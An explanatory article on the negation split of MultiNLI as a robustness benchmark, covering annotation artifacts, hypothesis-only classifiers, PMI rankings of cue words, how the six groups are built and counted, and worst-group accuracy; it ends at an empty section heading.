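# The negation split of MultiNLI as a test of robustness to spurious correlations

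## What the benchmark is and the ideas it rests on

The negation split of MultiNLI is a benchmark that measures how far a language model's accuracy falls when a word that usually appears with one answer appears with another. MultiNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs, each with one of three labels. The split divides the pairs into six groups, according to the correct label and whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never". A model's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the split in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* as one of three test cases for a training method aimed at rare groups; the other two used photographs of birds and of celebrities. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) still treats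 the six groups as a standard setup.

### The inference task

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise, which is assumed to be true. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) defines the three possible answers as entailment, if the hypothesis is true given the premise; contradiction, if it is false given the premise; and neutral, if the premise does not settle whether it is true.

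Three pairs from the collection illustrate the labels. The premise "met my first girlfriend that way" contradicts the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". The pair with the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy is labeled neutral, because the hypothesis may well be true but does not follow from the premise. The premise that a controller "received" a third transmission from an aircraft entails the hypothesis that the controller "got" one.

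The task is appealing as a benchmark because a model only has to pick one of three labels, but to pick correctly across varied text, it must deal with quantifiers, tense, belief, ambiguity and what a pronoun refers to. Williams, Nangia and Bowman, who built MultiNLI, made this argument in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). The reasoning holds only as long as a model cannot find the right label in an easier way.

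### How workers wrote the hypotheses

Williams and colleagues drew MultiNLI's premises from existing sentences in ten kinds of written and spoken American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents, fiction and the report of the 9/11 commission. They paid 387 workers to write the hypotheses. For each premise, they asked a worker to write one sentence that was "definitely correct" about the situation, one that "might be correct" and one that was "definitely incorrect". These became the hypotheses of the entailment, neutral and contradiction pairs, respectively. The dataset has about 433,000 pairs.

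This protocol pairs every premise with one hypothesis for each label, so the three labels are equally common in the raw collection, and a model that always gives the same answer is right about a third of the time. The premise alone also carries no information about the label, so a model can only tell the labels apart from the hypothesis or its relation to the premise.

For the development and test sets, Williams and colleagues had four more workers label each pair. The "gold" label was the one chosen by at least three of the five people, counting the pair's writer. Fewer than 2 percent of pairs had no such majority. This check catches wrong labels but does not remove telltale wording, because a contradiction written with little effort is still a contradiction, and the other workers will correctly label it as one.

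### Annotation artifacts and the classifier that never sees the premise

An annotation artifact is a pattern in a dataset that comes from the way annotators wrote or labelled it. The term in this sense comes from Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), who conjectured in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the framing of the writing task shapes the language workers choose. Workers paid to write three sentences about every premise will develop writing habits.

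Their example comes from SNLI, an earlier and larger corpus of image captions that workers extended in much the same way. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the entailment, the worker dropped detail and wrote that there were at least three people on the dock. For the neutral sentence, the worker added a motive, writing that the woman sells the sticks to provide for her family. For the contradiction, the worker inserted "not", writing that the woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) argues that workers use negation in contradictions because it is easy. Given a premise about a boy in a large pool, a worker can write that nobody is in a pool with hardly any thought.

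Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts do not make any individual example incorrect, but that the dataset as a whole over-represents certain kinds of entailment, neutral and contradiction sentences. Detecting this requires a statistical test, because the problem does not show when pairs are read one at a time. The simplest test is to withhold one sentence of each pair from the model.

A hypothesis-only classifier is trained to predict the label from the hypothesis without the premise. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) treats dependence on both sentences as a necessary condition for interesting inference. For example, "Nobody is in a pool" is neither entailed nor contradicted without a premise. If hypotheses contained no information about the labels, a classifier given only the hypothesis could do no better than always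 predicting the most common label. Both research groups found that it did much better than that on MultiNLI.

Part of what such a classifier learns may be knowledge of the world, since some hypotheses are implausible under almost any premise. Poliak and colleagues allow that using such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language. The result also shows only that the hypotheses contain information about the label, and a model trained on both sentences might not use it.

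### From a cue to six groups

A cue is any surface feature of the text that predicts the label in the data, such as the word "never" or the length of the sentence. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MultiNLI the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present as when it is absent.

When a cue predicts the label without settling it, researchers speak of a spurious correlation, though they define the term in different ways. Ravuru and Srivastava give a purely statistical definition. A label y and a feature value a form such a correlation if, in the training data,

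P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y),

that is, if knowing the feature changes the probability of the label. This is exact but very wide, since any informative feature passes, including one that a careful reader would also use. For Sagawa and colleagues a spurious correlation is a misleading heuristic that works for most training examples but does not always hold. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, require that the correlation be present in training and absent at test time. Taken literally, that last condition does not fit the negation split. Sagawa and colleagues shuffled the pairs at random into training, validation and test sets, so negation predicts contradiction in the test set about as well as it does in training. The change of conditions enters only through the scoring, which looks at each group separately.

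There is another reason to dispute the word "spurious" here. A Stanford course handout lists negation as a tricky case, because negating a sentence is our best way of establishing a relevant contradiction. The handout still classes it as an artifact, since one could build a dataset in which negation was associated with the other labels and people would not be confused.

To group the pairs, a program must first check each one for the cue. It records the result as an attribute, which is a property of the input with a small number of possible values. The negation attribute is yes if the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", and no otherwise. A group is the set of all pairs that share both a label and an attribute value, so three labels and two attribute values give six groups.

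| Correct label | Negation attribute: no | Negation attribute: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Premise: "Read for Slate's take on Jackson's findings." Hypothesis: "Slate had an opinion on Jackson's findings." | Premise: "There was silence for a moment." Hypothesis: "There was a short period of time where no one spoke." |
| Neutral | Premise: "… cooking over an open fire is a little more fun isn't it" Hypothesis: "i like the flavour of the food" | Premise: "that's not too bad" Hypothesis: "it's better than nothing" |
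| Contradiction | Premise: "if residents are unhappy, they can … go someplace else" Hypothesis: "residents are stuck here but they can't go anywhere else" | Premise: "The economy could be still better." Hypothesis: "The economy has never been better." |

Sagawa and colleagues give both entailments and the contradiction with "never" as representative examples. The other three pairs are from Rudner and colleagues, who give one for every group. The workers' habit produced many pairs like the one in the bottom right cell, a contradiction with negation. The two cells above it show the rare groups, neutral with negation and entailment with negation. The latter is the smaller, with less than 1 percent of the training pairs.

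The grid also shows that the mark depends on specific words rather than meaning. The program doesn't count "can't" as a negation, but it does count the "nothing" in "better than nothing", which doesn't deny anything. It ignores the "not" in one of the premises because it checks only hypotheses.

A model that relies on negation words may wrongly predict "contradiction" when one is present, or miss a contradiction that contains none. Sagawa and colleagues open with an example of the second error, but in practice the first matters more for the score. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), the worst group for models with standard training tends to be neutral examples with negation words.

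Naik and colleagues found a real case of the first error before the split existed. They took 100 pairs that the best sentence-encoding model of the time had got wrong, sorted them by apparent cause, and attributed 13 percent to strong negation words. In one of these pairs, enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King* "dwindles" in the premise, and the show is "no longer enthusiastically attended" in the hypothesis. The correct label is entailment, but the model predicted contradiction.

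### Two ways to average, and a toy case

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts a model to minimize its average loss over all training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Researchers ordinarily train BERT and RoBERTa this way. These two neural networks first learn from large amounts of unlabelled text by filling in hidden words, and are then trained further on a labelled task such as this one. Sagawa and colleagues used BERT, while Ravuru and Srivastava used both models.

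Average accuracy is the share of all test pairs that a model labels correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the accuracies on the separate groups. The two come apart because the average weights each group by its size. If group g holds n_g of the n test pairs, then

average accuracy = sum over all groups of (n_g / n) × (accuracy on g),

and a group with 1 percent of the pairs can move the average by one percentage point at most. The average loss that standard training minimizes decomposes in the same way, so a very small group has very little pull on what the model learns.

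To show the effect with invented numbers, suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs and, for simplicity, only two labels, with 500 entailments and 500 contradictions. "Never" occurs in 200 hypotheses, of which 190 are contradictions. Model A predicts "contradiction" whenever "never" appears and is 90% accurate on all other pairs. Model B gives "never" no special weight and is 90% accurate in every group.

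| Group | Pairs | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment without "never" | 490 | 441 | 441 |
| Entailment with "never" | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Contradiction without "never" | 310 | 279 | 279 |
| Contradiction with "never" | 190 | 190 | 171 |
| Average accuracy | | 91% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 90% |

Model A has the higher average accuracy, which counts every pair equally, because its rule gains 19 correct answers among the contradictions and loses 9 among the entailments. But it gets every entailment with "never" wrong, so worst-group accuracy reverses the ranking. Group DRO, the training method for which Sagawa and colleagues needed the benchmark, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. If the neutral label were restored, Model A's rule would fail on two groups, which are the rare groups in the real split.

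The toy case exaggerates, since BERT still gets about two thirds of its worst group right after standard training and so is not following a simple rule. Accuracy is also unstable when groups are small. In a group of ten pairs, one answer changes it by ten percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues therefore set aside half of their pairs for validation and testing, far more than in the original division of MultiNLI.

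We know why Model A fails because its description includes the rule it follows. For a real model such as BERT, we have only the low score, and a group may also score badly because its pairs are hard or because the model saw few like them. In the strict sense, a model relies on a cue if the cue changes its prediction in cases where the correct label stays the same. Ravuru and Srivastava distinguish this from correlation in the data, and they test for it by editing the cue out of a pair while preserving the relation between the sentences. The negation split involves no such edits, so we can only infer reliance from group accuracies.

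### Many patterns, one mark

Gururangan and colleagues found many links between hypotheses and labels besides the one between four negation words and contradiction. Entailed hypotheses tended to use general or approximate language, neutral ones tended to add causes and purposes, and sentence length was also informative. Even the most telling words were not very frequent, which the researchers took as a sign that workers drew on many different habits. The negation attribute covers one of these habits, using negation to write contradictions, and records it as yes or no. It does not record which of the four words occurred or its role in the sentence, and it ignores "not". This simplicity provides six groups that anyone can reconstruct and a single number for comparing methods. But a model might improve on the worst group while still exploiting all the workers' other habits, so it is unclear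 how much of the original finding that number reflects.

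## Finding the cue in hypotheses read without their premises

Gururangan and colleagues wanted to know how much of SNLI and MultiNLI a program could label from the hypotheses alone, and then which words made that possible. They found many such words, including negation words, which they had not set out to study.

### Labelling half a pair

They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, on hypotheses and their labels. fastText treats a sentence as a bag of words and bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) and ignores any further word order. For MultiNLI, they also gave it four-character sequences and dropped words that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data.

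On SNLI, fastText labelled 67.0 percent of the test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. MultiNLI has a "matched" test set, from the five genres in the training data, and a "mismatched" one, from five other genres. fastText scored 53.9 percent on the matched set and 52.3 percent on the mismatched set, compared with 35.4 and 35.2 percent for always choosing the most common label. A logistic regression and a neural inference model given only the hypothesis did about as well, so the result does not depend on fastText.

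The classifier's two MultiNLI scores differ by less than two points, although the lower one is for hypotheses about material absent from its training data, such as fundraising letters and the 9/11 report. Most of what it learned therefore seems to come from how the workers wrote, regardless of topic.

Gururangan and colleagues' conclusion that artifacts suffice to classify more than half of MultiNLI is generous, because random guessing would already label a third of the pairs correctly. If the classifier could identify the right label for a share k of the pairs and guessed randomly among the three labels on the rest, its accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/3. A score of 53.9 percent would then put k at about 31 percent. The same calculation gives about half for SNLI.

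Two other research efforts ran the same kind of test in 2018. Poliak and colleagues adapted InferSent, a neural sentence encoder, to read only hypotheses. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used naive Bayes, a much simpler method that picks the label y for which

P(y) × P(x₁ | y) × P(x₂ | y) × … × P(xₙ | y)

is largest, where x₁ to xₙ are the words of the hypothesis. More recently Christopher Román Jaimes, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, repeated the test with ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained network of the same family as BERT. It reached 89.4 percent on SNLI with both sentences and 61.6 percent with the hypothesis alone.

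| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| Gururangan and colleagues, fastText | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Poliak and colleagues, InferSent | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| Tsuchiya, naive Bayes | 63.3% | – | – |
| Jaimes, ELECTRA-Small | 61.6% | – | – |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since Poliak and colleagues scored MultiNLI on its development sets and Jaimes used SNLI's validation set. Still, counting single words does about as well as a pretrained network, so much of the signal must lie in individual words. Researchers still use the test as a diagnostic. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again trains an ELECTRA model on hypotheses alone.

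Tsuchiya's error counts show that naive Bayes recognised 68 percent of the entailments, 61 percent of the neutral hypotheses and 61 percent of the contradictions. One would expect a higher rate for contradictions if negation were the main giveaway in SNLI.

### Pointwise mutual information

To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training set:

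PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ].

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would do so if they were unrelated. The value is zero when the word is no more common under that label than chance predicts, and positive when it is more common. Dividing top and bottom by p(word) gives an equivalent form that is easier to work with:

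PMI(word, label) = log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ].

Jaimes gives counts for bigrams in SNLI, while Gururangan and colleagues ranked single words, but the PMI arithmetic is the same. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training set, always in a contradiction. Contradictions make up 183,187 of the 549,367 training pairs, or a third. The phrase raises the probability of contradiction from one third to one, so its PMI, using natural logarithms, is log 3, or 1.10, which is the highest possible score for a label that covers a third of the data.

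A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, also scores 1.10, so without a correction, misspellings and rare names would fill the top of the list. Gururangan and colleagues therefore applied add-100 smoothing, adding 100 to the count of every word under every label before computing anything. A word then needs many real occurrences to outweigh the added ones.

| Phrase | Count in contradictions | Count elsewhere | Share of contradictions after smoothing | PMI before | PMI after |
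|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody is" | 1,784 | 0 | 1,884 / 2,084 = 90% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| "nobody has" | 340 | 0 | 440 / 640 = 69% | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| An invented word seen once | 1 | 0 | 101 / 301 = 34% | 1.10 | 0.01 |

Other researchers treat rare words differently, which affects how prominent negation looks. Poliak and colleagues used the conditional probability p(label | word), discarded words that occur fewer than five times and sorted the most predictive ones by frequency. Jaimes first multiplied the logarithm above by the number of times the phrase and the label occur together. This ranked "in the" as the top bigram for contradiction in SNLI, although only 42 percent of its 33,127 occurrences are in contradictions. Jaimes then replaced the count with its logarithm, which put "nobody is" first and brought "no one", "are no", "nobody has" and "is no" into the top fifteen.

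### The top words

With smoothed PMI, Gururangan and colleagues obtained these top five words for each label, in order:

| Label | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, least, instrument, outside, animal | some, yes, something, sometimes, various |
| Neutral | tall, first, competition, sad, favorite | also, because, popular, many, most |
| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, no, tv, cat | never, no, nothing, any, none |

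Even these words appear in few hypotheses. In MultiNLI, "no" appears in 7.6 percent of contradicting hypotheses, "never" in 5.0, "any" in 4.1, "nothing" in 1.4 and "none" in 0.1. "Because" appears in 4.1 percent of neutral hypotheses, "many" in 2.2 and "popular" in 0.7. "Something" appears in 0.9 percent of entailed hypotheses and "sometimes" in 0.2.

Four of the five words with the highest PMI with contradiction in MultiNLI are negations. The fifth, "any", is not, but it often follows one in English, as in "there weren't any", which is probably why it ranks high. If so, its rank partly reflects the use of "not" and "n't", which are missing from the top five even though Gururangan and colleagues illustrate the use of negation in contradictions with a sentence containing "not". PMI scores each word separately, so it doesn't distinguish words that make a hypothesis a contradiction from words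 that often appear with them.

The researchers give "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" as examples of strong contradiction words, and Sagawa and colleagues later used the same four. "Nobody" is among the top five contradiction words for SNLI, "never" and "nothing" are among the top five for MultiNLI, and "no" is in both top fives. "None" ranks fifth for MultiNLI but is not one of the four examples.

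The printed share for "nobody", 0.1 percent of SNLI's contradictions, looks wrong. The 1,784 instances of "nobody is" alone would come to about 1 percent. Smoothing would also have lowered the score of a word found in only 0.1 percent of contradictions too much for it to rank first. The figure may leave out sentences that begin with a capitalised "Nobody".

### Habits of writing

Gururangan and colleagues attribute the words to shortcuts like those in the loading-dock example. They say workers wrote entailed sentences by replacing a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" or "beach" with "outdoors". For neutral sentences, they say, workers added reasons, adjectives ("tall", "sad") and superlatives ("favorite").

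Workers also wrote contradictions without negation. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity a caption describes, and "cat" probably ranks high because so many of the photographs behind SNLI show dogs. Poliak and colleagues independently found the same pattern. Three of their top ten contradiction words for SNLI refer to sleep, and they class four others, "Nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty", as universal negation. Only "Nobody" and "no" are negation words in the grammatical sense, but a worker can also use "alone" or "empty" to remove people from the scene.

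Workers may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions. SNLI's guidelines gave them an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and the sample neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the top entailment words, and purpose clauses are typical of neutral hypotheses. The sample contradiction, in which the pets are sitting on a couch, contains no negation, so workers did not get the habit of using negation in contradictions from the example.

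Hypothesis length also correlates with the label. In SNLI, neutral hypotheses have a median length of nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60 percent of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Half of all SNLI hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral. Workers seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8 percent of SNLI's entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others. Length matters less in MultiNLI, where long pairs lean toward entailment rather than neutral. Williams and colleagues found that 42 percent of the development pairs they tagged as longer than 20 words are entailments.

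These researchers inferred the workers' habits from the sentences, without watching them write or asking how they did it. The inference can be checked against pairs that were produced another way. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, turned questions and answers into statements and paired them with the passages the questions were about. A right answer gives an entailment, and a wrong one usually gives a non-entailment. They repeated the PMI ranking on 2,000 such pairs about film plots. The top words for non-entailment were "all", "police", "york", "car" and "can", none of them a negation, and length was almost unrelated to the label. These results fit the explanation that the cues come from workers' habits, although 2,000 pairs might be too few to reveal a weak cue.

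Tsuchiya made a similar comparison with SICK, a smaller dataset whose sentences also come from image captions but were produced with hand-written rules. Naive Bayes did no better than the majority baseline, as both scored 56.7 percent. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because SICK has only 4,500 training pairs, more than half of them neutral, and the classifier answered "neutral" for all but eight of the 4,927 test hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which negation was highly predictive of SICK's labels. Some of the link between negation and contradiction therefore arises even when hurried workers don't write the hypotheses.

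Two of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested also suggest that not every hypothesis-only score comes from writing habits. In one, programs had built hypotheses from templates, such as "Experts were sentient", and the classifier reached 86.6 percent against a baseline of 65.4, partly because it could learn what kinds of things are sentient. In the other, automatic word substitution had left many of the false hypotheses ungrammatical, and the classifier apparently used the bad grammar as a cue. A short list of giveaway words would not have revealed either pattern.

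Hypotheses written by language models show some of the same patterns as those written by people. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that both use negation words in contradictions. Many of the words that gave away the label also came from the prompt, including "There" in GPT-4's entailments, "catch" in Llama's neutral sentences and "couch" in Mistral's contradictions. All three words are in the example that SNLI's workers saw. The follow-up, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), again found that a naive Bayes classifier using single words clearly beat the majority baseline. Saving effort can explain these patterns in paid workers but not in language models, so the task and its examples must account for part of the effect. But the models were trained on human text and may have picked up the patterns there.

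### How reliable the cue is, and how common

A cue can predict a label reliably and still matter little because it is rare. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, collected the SNLI pairs that contain "no", "not" or "n't" and found that 58.4 percent are contradictions and 20.0 percent are entailments. But only 3.3 percent of all contradictions in SNLI contain a negation, compared with 1.1 percent of entailments.

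Since a third of the pairs are contradictions, these figures imply that negation occurs in about

3.3% × (1/3) / 58.4% ≈ 1.9%

of all SNLI pairs. A rule that guesses at random but answers "contradiction" whenever it meets a negation would gain about half a percentage point over pure guessing.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, call the two quantities productivity and coverage. A cue's productivity is how often it picks the right answer when it applies, and its coverage is the share of all cases to which it applies. They studied a task in which a model must choose which of two assumptions connects a reason to a claim. Choosing the one with "not" is right 61 percent of the time, barely more often than negation indicates contradiction in SNLI, though chance is 50 percent with two options. But the rule applies to 64 percent of the dataset.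 BERT's best accuracy was 77 percent with the whole argument and 71 percent with only the two assumptions.

Williams and colleagues used a parser to tag linguistic features in the MultiNLI development set and found negation in 31 percent of the pairs, compared with 5 percent in SNLI. Of the tagged MultiNLI pairs, 48 percent are contradictions. The 31 percent is high partly because their definition of negation is much broader than the four words that define the split. Gururangan and colleagues used a narrower measure, by which the shares of MultiNLI contradictions with "never", "no" and "nothing" add up to 14 percent. Either way, the cue is far more common in MultiNLI than in SNLI, so MultiNLI is the better dataset for building groups around it.

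### What the counts leave open

All these statistics describe sentences and labels, not how a model behaves when it also has the premise. Jaimes nevertheless argues that the hypothesis-only score should replace the majority baseline, and that accuracy on SNLI between 33.3 and 61.6 percent likely rests on spurious correlations. The new baseline is sensible, but the claim about accuracy does not follow from the score. A model that also reads the premise might compare the two sentences to label the same pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right.

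Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair "Easy" if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone and "Hard" if it had not. They then scored three leading models that read both sentences. The best, DIIN, correctly labelled 87.6 percent of the Easy pairs in the matched MultiNLI test set and 64.1 percent of the Hard ones. The other two models had larger gaps between their Easy and Hard scores. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

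The gap is suggestive but has other possible explanations. A model that reproduced fastText's answers would get every Hard pair wrong, so DIIN must have learned much more than that. Easy pairs may also be easy to classify from both sentences, as when the hypothesis replaces "dog" with "animal". The Hard pairs also contain artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting all contradictions containing "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels.

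A hypothesis-only test also cannot detect cues that involve both sentences, so a dataset could pass it and still contain them. In the SNLI pairs examined by Dasgupta and colleagues, 12.2 percent of contradictions had a word in one sentence and its opposite in the other, almost four times the share with a negation. Only 8.5 percent of the 1,000 pairs with the most words in common were contradictions.

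A more direct approach is to change the premise and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that a hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. Models trained on both sentences could change their answers to match, even when the hypothesis strongly favoured the original label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and datasets and found that some models still rely on correlations between part of the input and the label, depending on the task and the data.

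## Turning four words into an attribute and six groups

Word statistics can show that a cue exists. To score a model, Sagawa and colleagues also had to decide for every pair in MultiNLI whether the hypothesis contains the cue.

### Building the split

About 90 percent of MultiNLI's pairs are in the original training set, 5 percent in the public development sets and 5 percent in test sets with hidden labels. Researchers can score a model on the hidden sets only through online leaderboards, which do not give accuracy by group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the public pairs and made their own test set from them.

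Sagawa and colleagues dropped pairs without a consensus label. PyTorch, a machine-learning library that offers the dataset for download, lists 392,702 training pairs, 9,815 matched development pairs and 9,832 mismatched ones, with the dropped pairs already excluded. These add up to 412,349. Sagawa and colleagues report 206,175 training pairs, which is half that total, rounded up, so they must have pooled the original training set with both development sets. Each development set began with 10,000 pairs, so the filter removed only 353.

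They then randomly assigned 50 percent of the pool to training, 20 percent to validation and 30 percent to testing. Holstege and colleagues count 82,462 validation pairs, which leaves 123,712 for the test set. Entailments with a negation word make up about 0.7 percent of the data, so the two original development sets together would contain roughly 145 of them, compared with about 900 in the new test set.

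Pooling also changed the quality of the test labels. Williams and colleagues had extra workers check only the development and test pairs, so about 95 percent of the pool has only its writer's label. Labeling mistakes matter most in the small groups. If workers had accidentally entered 1 percent of the contradictions with negation in the entailment box, those roughly 110 pairs would make up 7 percent of the smallest group.

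Sagawa and colleagues then marked each hypothesis that contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Their released code stores the mark in a field called "sentence2_has_negation", where "sentence2" is the hypothesis. Neither their paper nor the code's README specifies how the words are matched. The README refers readers who want a different attribute to the script that generates the data file.

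The script evidently matches whole words, since it marks only 16 percent of contradictions. A search for the letters "no" anywhere would also catch "not", "know" and "another", and would mark far more. Gururangan and colleagues' figures for "no", "never" and "nothing" as whole words add up to 14 percent. The other two points could come from "nobody", or from capitalized words, such as "No" at the start of a sentence, if the script ignores case.

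Finally, they combined the attribute with the label to form the six groups. The released file records each pair's attribute and its part of the split. Running the script again would shuffle the pairs differently, so researchers who want the same groups have to use the file. Holstege and colleagues' counts from 2026 match the two training figures that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019.

### Counting the groups

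Sagawa and colleagues give only the total and the size of the smallest group. Holstege and colleagues list all six groups in the training set:

| Correct label | Without a negation word | With a negation word | Total | Share with a negation word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 | 68,656 | 16.3% |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 | 68,897 | 2.2% |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 | 68,622 | 2.9% |
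| All | 191,504 | 14,671 | 206,175 | 7.1% |

The largest group is 44 times the size of the smallest. Three figures describe how the mark relates to contradiction. Precision is the share of marked hypotheses that are contradictions:

11,158 / 14,671 ≈ 76%.

Coverage is the share of contradictions that have the mark:

11,158 / 68,656 ≈ 16%.

This is how Ravuru and Srivastava use the word, whereas Niven and Kao's coverage is the share of all cases to which a cue applies, which here would be 7.1 percent. The odds ratio compares the odds of contradiction with and without the mark. There are 11,158 marked contradictions to 3,513 other marked pairs, and 57,498 unmarked contradictions to 134,006 other unmarked pairs, so the odds ratio is

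(11,158 / 3,513) / (57,498 / 134,006) ≈ 7.4.

The cue is therefore strong when it occurs, but it is usually absent. Its absence tells us very little, since 30 percent of unmarked hypotheses are contradictions, compared with 33 percent of all hypotheses. A program given only whether a pair is marked would do best by answering "contradiction" for marked pairs and "entailment" for the rest. It would be right 38.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.4 percent for always answering "entailment". fastText reached 53.9 percent from the full hypotheses, so most of what it learned must come from other features of the hypotheses.

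The attribute is much more useful for predicting the label in Waterbirds, the bird-photograph dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built for the same study. They pasted 95 percent of the waterbirds onto water and 95 percent of the landbirds onto land. A program given only the background could label 95 percent of the training photographs correctly, and either background would be informative. They describe their three test cases as having a similar structure, and they do form the groups in a similar way, but the cases differ in how much a model could gain from the attribute.

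The counts also explain why contradictions without a negation word are not the worst group in practice. They make up 84 percent of all contradictions and 28 percent of the training set, so a model that missed most of them would have poor average accuracy. Errors on the 3,513 pairs in the rare groups lower the average much less.

### Four words or twenty-one

The four words cover only a small part of English negation. They leave out "not", "n't", "none", "neither", "nowhere" and "without", as well as prefixes such as "un-" and verbs such as "fail" and "lack". Omitting "not" and its contractions matters a great deal, but omitting "none" hardly matters because it occurs in about 0.1 percent of contradictions, or some 70 training pairs.

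Ravuru and Srivastava's search for spurious patterns in MultiNLI produced a longer list of 21 forms: "never", "no", "not", "none", "nothing" and 16 contractions, such as "can't", "don't" and "mustn't". Their rule, published as a line of code, splits the hypothesis at spaces and checks whether any piece is identical to a form on the list.

| | Four words | 21 forms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs examined | 206,175 | sample of 5,000 |
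| Share of hypotheses marked | 7.1% | about 20% |
| Precision for contradiction | 76% | 53% |
| Coverage of contradictions | 16% | 32% |
| Odds ratio | 7.4 | 2.86 |

In their introduction, Ravuru and Srivastava attach the odds ratio of 2.86 to the word "never", but their tables show that it belongs to the whole list. The 20 percent in the table is not their figure. It follows from the other two, given that a third of the sample are contradictions:

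0.316 × (1/3) / 0.53 ≈ 0.20.

The columns use different samples and matching rules, so small differences between them mean little, but these differences are large enough to estimate how well the added forms predict contradiction. In every 100 hypotheses, the longer list matches about 19.9, including 10.5 contradictions, and the four words match 7.1, including 5.4 contradictions. The added forms would then account for 12.8 matches and 5.1 contradictions, a precision of 40 percent. The true figure may be a few points higher, because the longer list misses some hypotheses that the four words match. Even so, "not" and its contractions seem to be only slightly more common in contradictions than expected by chance, which would explain why "not" is missing from Gururangan and colleagues' top five.

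This is a good reason to leave "not" out of a benchmark about cues. Treating "not" as a sign of contradiction would help a model little, so adding it would dilute the correlation the groups are supposed to isolate. The rare groups would grow from 3,513 training pairs to about 19,000, which would make accuracy on them easier to measure. But training would also include many more counterexamples, and the model would probably make fewer errors on them.

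Because the list is short, the groups "without negation" contain a lot of negation. If the longer list's coverage holds for the whole training set, it would mark about 21,700 contradictions, 10,500 more than the four words do. The unmarked group would then contain nearly as many contradictions with a negation as the marked one. The difference in accuracy between marked and unmarked pairs is therefore a difference between sentences that contain one of the four words and all others, rather than between sentences with and without negation.

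Other researchers have drawn the line in other places. Bruno and Roth (2022), in *LawngNLI*, count "no", "not", "never", "none", "nobody", "nothing", "neither", "nor", "cannot" and any word containing "n't". This list is closer to the grammatical category, though it too lacks "without". They applied it to several datasets, which shows how far the link between negation and contradiction depends on the data:

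| Share of hypotheses with a negation word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A combined collection that includes SNLI and MultiNLI | 7.4% | 6.9% | 19.7% |
| ConTRoL, from civil service exams | 9.4% | 7.8% | 10.7% |
| ContractNLI, from contracts | 28.4% | 39.1% | 1.2% |
| LawngNLI, from legal opinions | 57.9% | 58.3% | 58.6% |

In ContractNLI, a negation word is a sign that the hypothesis does not contradict the premise. That dataset has only 17 different hypotheses, so a few sentences can reverse the pattern found in MultiNLI. The rates in LawngNLI are nearly equal because Bruno and Roth deliberately balanced negation across the labels when they built it.

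### Sentences that a word match files oddly

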